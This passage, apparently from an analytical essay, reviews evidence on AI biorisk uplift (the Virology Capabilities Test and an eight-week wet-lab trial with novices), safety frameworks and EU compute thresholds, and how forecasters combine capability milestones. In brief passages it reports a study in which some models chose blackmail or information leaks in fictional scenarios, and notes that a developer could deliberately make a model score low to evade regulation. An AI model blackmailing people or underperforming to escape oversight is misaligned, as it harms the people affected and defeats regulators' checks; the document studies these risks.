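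But the arithmetic assumes one attempt per step. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing a step is 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven is 39%. Small improvements also multiply across steps. If AI raised the chance of passing each step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 8%, which is still low but ten times higher.

Each kind of test covers different steps to a biological attack. Written questions test knowledge, including why experiments fail. Planning tasks cover preparation, and trials with people in a laboratory cover some of the practical work. Real attacks are too rare to check any of these tests against. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that it is hard to identify the barriers to an attack, and harder still to know whether AI is lowering them.

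### Models overtake experts on paper

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio developed with several research groups. In a typical question, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and identifies the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, the designers wanted questions that a web search could not answer, including some about know-how that people usually learn from colleagues. They left out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

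TIME reported the first results in April 2025. The later figures come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, of May 2026.

| Who took the test | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialities | April 2025 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 37.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Novices with help from language models | February 2026 | 28% |
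| Latest models, alone | May 2026 | 55–61% |

The latest scores are about level with those of teams of top virologists. (Scores from different reports may not be comparable, because some developers use only part of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no image.)

METR (2026) reports that o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields, but it also got more than half of the questions wrong. A model can outscore a specialist and still be an unreliable adviser, especially to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong.

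*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early studies of whether language models help with planning and other computer-based tasks. In OpenAI's study of 100 participants, GPT-4 improved accuracy at most slightly compared with internet access, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without a language model. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Better models probably explain some of the change in results, though the tasks also differed.

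### General science and hazardous knowledge

General science scores can overstate what a model knows about hazards. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 commercial models 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most covered ordinary background science, but 304 dealt specifically with hazards. A smaller set of 138 questions was "enabling", the paper's term for questions closer to what a person would need for misuse.

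Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, scored 67.5% on the whole collection and 50.7% on the enabling questions. This 16.8-point drop was the largest for any model. On all 304 hazard questions, no model fell by more than 7.3 points, and the average drop was 3.8.

The enabling questions may just be harder, so the ranking of the models matters more than the drop in scores. The ranking on the 304 hazard questions correlates at 0.93 with the ranking on the whole collection. For the 138 enabling questions, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.83, or about 0.6 without the three oldest models. Release date therefore accounts for some of the agreement, as in other benchmark comparisons. In one reversal, Kimi K3 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 2.6 points overall but trailed it by 10.9 on the enabling questions.

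Chance could explain much of this, because there are so few models and questions. The results are also weak evidence about biology, since 265 of the 304 hazard questions are about chemistry. The results are more consistent with a common factor plus some variation than with a separate class of hazardous knowledge.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core series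 that models how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group a sample came from.

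Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

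After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The model gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than one planned before the results were in, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine completions does.

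### What nine completions can exclude

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that with so few completions, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, the result would have been six against three, and the main finding would have been that AI doubles the success rate.

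Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. It would have missed a tripling about one time in four. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect.

The trial is more informative about absolute numbers than about ratios. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by up to 10 percentage points or raising it by up to 7. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The 15-point gain the forecasters expected is well outside the range compatible with the data, but the ratio they expected, 2.25, is within the compatible range for ratios. Their clear error was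 to overestimate how many novices would finish.

METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable if the risk depends on how many more novices become capable, but the trial does not rule out that AI already doubles the small number who do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

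### Hands, users or weak models

One explanation is that hands-on skill is a separate class of ability, as Moravec's paradox would suggest for physical work in general. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn bench work by watching it. But the cell-growing task counts against this explanation. The researchers expected it to be especially hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most.

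*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks, suggests that many failures began before the bench work. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The trial's original records suggested that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the bench work had looked like the main obstacle.

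However, many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original records. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had made their mistake in planning. Some of those 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench even with the right materials and method, as the other 17 did.

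SecureBio, which developed the VCT, did this analysis with RAND, so it has some interest in showing that knowledge matters. The notebook counts are still fairly hard to dismiss, and the trial's own paper also reports that models often recommended the wrong materials. But the counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show how much better that group would have done with correct advice.

Weak models are therefore part of the explanation, even though some of the same models had beaten experts on the VCT. The experts who wrote the VCT's questions knew which details mattered. A novice may leave out an important detail and not notice when the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written requests much worse than models from 2026.

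This supports another explanation, that people got less help from the models than they could have. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. People who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, but that comparison was too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

Written tasks provide better evidence because they don't require hands-on skill. Novices with AI scored 28% on the VCT, about half of what the latest models score alone, though those novices may have had older models. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a similar result in a medical study of nearly 1,300 people. Participants read a description of an illness and had to decide what was wrong and what to do. Those with a language model did no better than those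 who used other sources, although the models do very well on medical exams. People often didn't know what to tell the model, and its answers mixed good advice with bad.

Poor advice and difficulty using the models could together explain most of the gap between the VCT and the trial without a separate hands-on ability, though these data cannot rule one out. A future trial could test for such an ability by adding a third group that gets written advice from a human virologist. If those novices also failed, better models that only gave written advice would not help much either.

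The explanation also determines how far the result applies to other dangers. If METR's account is right, the trial is probably informative about many of them, because benchmark scores correlate highly across fields. If the obstacle was hands-on lab work, we can learn little from the trial about cyberattacks, which models can carry out themselves. If the obstacle was novices' difficulty in using the models, a similar gap could appear wherever a novice has to act on a model's advice.

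### Newer models and more skilled users

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four to set up, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR recommends about two such trials a year to check whether benchmark results still correspond to practical help.

For now, the main evidence about newer models is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts, and they expect that future trials could find a larger effect. Nobody knows how much larger, because a novice who gets the materials right still has to do the lab work.

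People other than novices might also misuse a model. Anthropic stated in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

A well-resourced group can hire people who already have the laboratory skills, so in the product form the factor for hands-on skill is close to 1 and the outcome depends more on the knowledge that models have. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI may help experts more than novices because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The VCT could therefore be a better guide to what models add for specialists than for beginners, although much of the public worry has been about beginners.

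Anthropic's statement is the company's judgment of its own model, and checking it with a trial would be much harder than testing novices. METR points out that teams of experts are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

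## Safety rules that use general ability as a warning sign

Laboratory trials with novices are too expensive and slow to repeat for every new model. Companies and regulators therefore first use cheaper measures, such as ordinary benchmark scores or the computing power used in training, to decide which models need closer examination. This works only if dangerous abilities rise with general ability, so such rules already rely on a common factor.

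### Microsoft's leading indicators

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy (including AI research); loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. Microsoft first tests for most of these indirectly, using benchmarks of six general abilities it considers precursors of the dangerous ones: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and advanced software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, testers then do a deeper assessment in which they try to bring out the dangerous ability itself, for example by training the model further or giving it better tools.

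Microsoft uses a benchmark as a warning sign only if the best models typically score below 70%. Near the top of the scale, a large gain in ability barely changes the score, so a nearly saturated test would give little warning. But models now pass 70% on benchmarks quickly. ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have qualified at its release in March 2026 but not by December, when the best model scored 81% with the standard harness.

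Because the tests keep changing, no fixed score can serve as the warning sign. The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined frontier performance relative to existing models. A model had to significantly exceed the best existing results in one of the six general abilities, or beat them in most of the six. A model that only matched a rival's would not count, even if the rival's model was already dangerous. The 2026 version has no such definition, which leaves more to the judgment of Microsoft's staff.

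Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful leading indicator "currently" and plans to move towards direct tests of the dangers as those tests improve.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose a regulator has 100 new models to check, and 10 of them have some dangerous ability. A general test costs $5,000 per model, and a specific test that always gives the right answer costs $500,000. Running the specific test on every model would cost $50 million. Running the general test on all 100 and the specific test on the 20 highest scorers would cost $10.5 million.

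How many dangerous models this misses depends on how strongly the general score correlates with the dangerous ability. The figures below assume that both follow a bell curve and that the 10 dangerous models are the ones strongest in the dangerous ability.

| Correlation | Models sent to the specific test | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
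| 0.9 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 11 | $10.5 million |
| 0.7 | 20 | 7 | 3 | 13 | $10.5 million |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 16 | $10.5 million |
| 0.7 | 40 | 9 | 1 | 31 | $20.5 million |

Even with a correlation of 0.7, about the median Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks, the rule misses 3 in 10 dangerous models. The regulator can make up for a weaker correlation by lowering the general score that triggers a specific test, as in the last row, but this requires nearly twice as much testing. The extra testing is usually worthwhile, because a false alarm wastes one specific test, whereas a missed model is released without the safeguards it needs. Microsoft repeats its general tests at least every six months, but a repeat catches a missed model only if its general score has risen since the last test.

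The relevant correlation is among models under review at the same time. Published figures often cover several years of models, so they overstate this correlation. Among the newer models in the study by Jin and colleagues, for example, general scores correlated with scores on the enabling questions at only about 0.6.

### Computing power in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, applies this label to models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By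 a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The reasoning goes from computing power to capability, then from capability to danger. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of both the capabilities and the risks.

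The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and whether the model handles text, images or other material. Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Several of these criteria have little to do with general ability. For example, a mediocre model could do widespread harm if it had hundreds of millions of users.

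The main argument for using computing power is that regulators can know it early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Benchmarks can't be run until the model exists. Computing power is also hard to fake, and models trained with more of it predict text better, in a fairly regular way.

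The main argument against a computing-power threshold is that reaching the same ability takes less computing power every year. If efficiency tripled annually (an invented rate), a model that needed 10²⁵ operations this year could be matched with about 10²⁴ in two years, far below the threshold. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between computing power and ability was becoming less predictable, with small models often beating larger ones. Reasoning models weaken the link further because part of their performance comes from computation done after training, while they work on an answer.

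Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can designate dangerous small models individually, so the threshold only needs to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would raise it to 10²⁶ because the current threshold also captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The computing power used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold rise would keep the threshold up to date for only about a year and a half.

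Their reply works for a regulator that wants to see new abilities first, but by making it they concede most of Hooker's point about danger. They also report that computing power helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. A dangerous ability may be one of those individual tasks.

Microsoft's rules also use computing power indirectly. The 2025 framework required the general tests for any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ operations, citing an "(imperfect) correlation" between computing power and performance. The 2026 version instead requires them for models covered by AI laws in the EU, California or New York. Computing power still affects which models are tested, because the EU law relies on it, and the test results then determine which models get the deeper assessment.

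### A proposal to measure capability instead

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, released a collection of studies by outside experts on how to apply the Act. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests classifying models by a single score from several benchmarks. This is the closest thing to an official proposal to replace computing power with a capability measure, but it is the experts' opinion, not the Commission's. The computing threshold of 10²⁵ was still in the law in July 2026.

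Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models. They used the first principal component, which accounted for 69% of the variance, as the score.

A regulator would calculate it by multiplying a model's score (from 0 to 1) on each of four benchmarks by a fixed weight, adding the products and subtracting 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 2.30 for the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (short programs).

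The regulator would also choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The example reference model was GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

Small errors in benchmark scores could change a model's legal status. Mistral Large missed the threshold by only 0.05. By a rough calculation, random errors of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark, the smallest that Hobbhahn and colleagues tried, would typically shift the total by about 0.13. The developer of a borderline model would therefore have good reason to run the tests again.

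The proposal would also clear any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, an inexpensive first test, without running the other tests. In the demonstration, this rule would have cleared DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of early 2025. It came 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, came 32nd with 2.7%. Guessing among the ten options should give about 10%, so the test had probably failed there too. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that their setup was flawed and only meant to show that the method could work. But the error shows that a screening test can miss a capable model even if general and dangerous ability are perfectly correlated.

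A developer could also deliberately make its model score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues think the damage to the developer's reputation would discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. That seems right for a model on public sale, but less so for one a company keeps for its own use.

They don't claim that their score measures danger. They also say that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities, which weakens the case for using one general score as a warning of every danger.

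### When developers declared thresholds

If dangerous abilities depend on one common factor and the thresholds need similar levels of it, models should cross them at about the same time. The developers' own system cards and announcements give these dates:

| Date | Developer and model | Danger | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not excluded |
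| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry, High | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, High | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Judged not reached |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Not excluded |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Declared reached |

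(Anthropic's threshold for AI research is missing because the company had not settled by November 2026 whether its models had crossed it.)

Models reached OpenAI's three thresholds within 14 months. Epoch AI measured progress of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 14 months corresponds to about 16 points, somewhat less than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The range of general ability over which models become dangerous therefore looks fairly narrow. The gap between High in biology and High in cybersecurity was about seven months, no longer than the gap between High and Critical within cybersecurity. The difference in dates can thus be explained without supposing that biology and cyberattacks depend on separate abilities.

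But the dates are weak evidence for a common factor, partly because some declarations were precautionary. "Treated as reached" means that OpenAI could no longer confidently rule out the ability, which may happen well before a model has it. In the summer when OpenAI made its declaration on biology, the trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI. Precaution can also make the dates cluster, because a company that sees a model do very well in general has reason to worry about every danger it can't test properly. It may then declare several thresholds within a short time even if the dangerous abilities are unrelated.

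The thresholds also differ in difficulty, even when they share a label. Microsoft rates autonomy as High when a model can recover from complex errors and do a range of tasks that take a person several days. Its High level for biological weapons includes giving an expert meaningful help with a novel threat. These levels weren't chosen to require the same general ability, so if models reached them two years apart, the reason could be that one was harder to reach.

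Many thresholds are also too vague for anyone to say exactly when a model crosses them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety rules of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Two careful companies could therefore test the same model and declare the threshold crossed months apart.

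The strongest hint that dangerous capabilities advance at different rates comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its model had reached the lower weapons threshold, but more than a year later it still judged that a much stronger model had not reached the higher one. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating went from High to Critical in seven months. Dangerous capability may be advancing more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity, perhaps because so much biological work happens in a laboratory. But the two companies define their thresholds differently, and the step between Anthropic's thresholds may be larger than the step between OpenAI's.

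Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. General benchmarks may be most useful here, because a specific test can only find a danger that somebody has thought of. A company that sees a sharp rise in general ability at least has a reason to look more widely, even if it doesn't know where.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

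All of these rules mainly concern ability, but harm also depends on what a model tends to do. Suppose a weak model attempts a harmful action in 50% of cases and succeeds in 10% of its attempts, so it does harm in 5% of cases. A stronger model that attempts the action in only 10% of cases but succeeds in 90% of its attempts does harm in 9% of cases, so it is more dangerous even though it attempts harm less often. A general ability index would understate the growth in danger if tendencies got worse as ability rose, and overstate it if they improved.

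*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ability, measured by combined MMLU and GPQA scores, with how often they avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in fictional scenarios where they could do so. Among 21 models, the correlation was −0.45, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Adding 19 new models weakened it to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07, or practically zero.

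The change may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.78. The safest reading is that these data don't establish any general relationship. Individual models differed enormously. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%, although o3-mini was much the better of the two at science. After adjusting for ability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the rankings. How a company trains its models may therefore matter more for this tendency than how capable they are. (The scenarios are fictional, and a model that avoids blackmail in them might behave differently in real work.)

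Some safety tests also fail to separate ability from tendency. AgentHarm gives models harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models, but it had the second-lowest science score. It may have refused more often than the others, or it may have tried and failed. If failure explains much of its safety score, a more capable model with the same tendencies would look less safe.

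Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation to its list of dangers in 2026, but it has not yet set risk levels for either and says it is still researching how to test for them. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another expert study for the EU, proposes using capability tests and safety benchmarks together as triggers. Wang and colleagues' results support measuring the two separately, but they also show that choosing the safety benchmark would be hard. Their three tests ranked the same 18 models in different orders, so a model could pass or fail depending on which test the regulator picked.

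## How forecasters combine milestones

A safety rule can be based on one score at a time, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI will become dangerous, or do most human work, has to combine many milestones into one probability or date. That estimate depends heavily on whether AI reaches the milestones together.

Suppose ten milestones each have a 60% chance of falling by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fall is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If one common factor determines them all, either all ten fall or none does, so the chance that all ten fall is 60%, about a hundred times higher. The table adds two cases in between. In the table's model, each milestone falls when a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution passes a set level, and every pair of these quantities has the same correlation.

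| Correlation | All ten fall | At least one falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 87% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

The expected number of fallen milestones is six in every row. Correlation makes it more likely that all ten fall and less likely that at least one falls, so a forecaster needs to know whether the outcome in question depends on all the milestones or on any one of them. An AI that replaces every office worker needs all the abilities involved, whereas a company with ten danger thresholds must act as soon as a model crosses one.

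The same arithmetic applies to forecasters' mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top forecasters put only a 5% chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem that year. If ten 5% events were unrelated, the chance of all ten happening would be about one in ten trillion. If one factor drove all ten, the chance would be one in twenty, which is ordinary bad luck. Some experts therefore treat the misses as "one big correlated failure" and expect later errors to even out. But forecasters could revise their views every year, and Astral Codex Ten reports that their forecasts were too slow again the next year,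 which is hard to attribute to luck.

### A chain of ten steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 contest entry that transformative AGI by 2043 was less than 1% likely. They defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They named ten necessary events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

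| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
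| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Leaving out the last five steps raises the result only to 1.1%, so most of the pessimism comes from the steps about technology and cost. The typical step has a 58% chance (the geometric mean), so the product is close to the 0.6% for ten independent milestones.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even for correlated steps, but the later probabilities should then be high. In the first table, with a correlation of 0.75, the first milestone has a 60% chance of falling, and the other nine average about 92% each once the earlier ones have fallen. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected critics to say they had ignored this, and replied that they had allowed for it by assuming that a world on its way to AGI would have far cheaper chips and would build chip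 factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also assumed that such a world would face more risk of war and of restrictive regulation, which lowers the later probabilities.

This reply does not answer an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. If five independent quantities are each as likely to be above average as below it, all five will be above average only one time in 32, but their sum will be above its average half the time. Conditional probabilities don't help, because the quantities are independent and each conditional probability is still 50%. The mistake is to require all five to be above average. Christiano thought most of the ten steps were like the terms of that sum, because each makes AGI easier or harder and good luck in one can make up for trouble in another. For example, a very capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak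 one would need excellent ones. Similarly, a war that delays progress by three years matters only if there were less than three years to spare. In item response theory terms, he was defending the additive form against the product form, with obstacles in place of abilities.

Sanders replied that he had claimed only that a war might delay AGI past 2043, not that it would make AGI impossible. He also defended some steps as real requirements. For example, many people would operate a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly anyone hires them to, which suggests that robots' bodies are inadequate whatever controls them.

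The two men agreed that much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. If AI greatly speeds up research, success at the first steps makes all the later ones easier, so the probabilities of those later steps should be close to 1. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic supports Christiano's view, though it covers only one company.

The 0.4% is also an estimate for a very demanding target, which includes cheap robots and labour at under $25 an hour. Breaking into a company's network requires neither, so someone could accept every number in the chain and still expect a dangerous ability within a few years.

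### Two questions with a slowest member

Two popular questions on the forecasting site Metaculus require one system to reach several milestones. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has four criteria. Separate systems have met or come close to meeting all four.

| Criterion | Closest public result |
|---|---|
| Pass a typed Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a former chatbot contest | In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats |
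| Score 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, and later models have probably passed 90% |
| Score about 600 of 800 in mathematics on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023 |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, after less than 100 hours of play | Go-Explore, a specialised program, explored them by 2018, but with far more practice |

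A single system has to do all this, so combining Go-Explore with GPT-4 would not count. The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game.

Observers disagree about which criterion is delaying the question's resolution. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, Ethan Mollick thinks only the game is left. He also credits GPT-3 with passing the schemas, but GPT-3's best-known result was on the original, easier set. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test, because it is the only criterion with an opponent who looks for the system's weak points. One trader bet against the milestone on the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the game and the rule about a single system.

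The date depends mostly on the slowest criterion, whichever it is. Suppose three of the four criteria each have a 95% chance of being met by the end of next year and the fourth has a 50% chance. The chance of meeting all four is 43% if they are independent and 50% if one factor drives them all. Correlation hardly matters when one criterion is far behind, although it changed the probability a hundredfold for ten equally likely milestones.

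The median forecast for the easier question has barely moved, which suggests that it doesn't closely track general ability. In late October 2025 the median date was 17 October 2027, and a year later it was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier. In that year models went from failing simple unfamiliar games to beating most of them, and the median for the harder question moved by more than two and a half years, from June 2033 to November 2030. The easier question's date may depend less on what models can do than on whether anyone tests a leading model on a 1984 video game under the right conditions. The range around the 2026 median begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast, so some forecasters seem to think that a qualifying system already exists.

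A developer could also meet the criteria by training for them directly. A forum commenter argues that an "AGI" that met these indicators would not necessarily be dangerous, and gives the example of training GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the game. The resulting single system could pass, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

The harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, average 90% on exams in dozens of subjects, score 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model car from its kit. The two written tests are roughly within reach of current models, so the date may well depend on the model car. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030,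 ten months before they expect a "general" system. This contradiction may not be real, because fewer people answered the question about superintelligence and the medians of skewed forecasts can't simply be added. But the order makes sense if forecasters expect AI to become superintelligent before it can assemble the model car.

### A benchmark plus what it leaves out

Other forecasters add up times instead of multiplying probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. For the scenario's main forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated in *Timelines Forecast* when a company would have a "superhuman coder". A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's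 best engineer.

Their preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with a benchmark that forecasters can extrapolate. They used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score, such as making training code faster. At the time, the best model scored about 0.6, and skilled people given eight hours had a median score of 0.66. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, as saturation. An S-shaped curve through past record scores reached that level in 2026. They then listed what a model that saturates RE-Bench would still lack, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Two forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, did the same.

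| Gap (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
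| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sum somewhat understates the median total, because each estimate has a long tail of high values. According to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch roughly agreed about when models would saturate RE-Bench. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what the benchmark leaves out. The largest difference concerns work with vague goals and no automatic tests, where METR later found models weakest.

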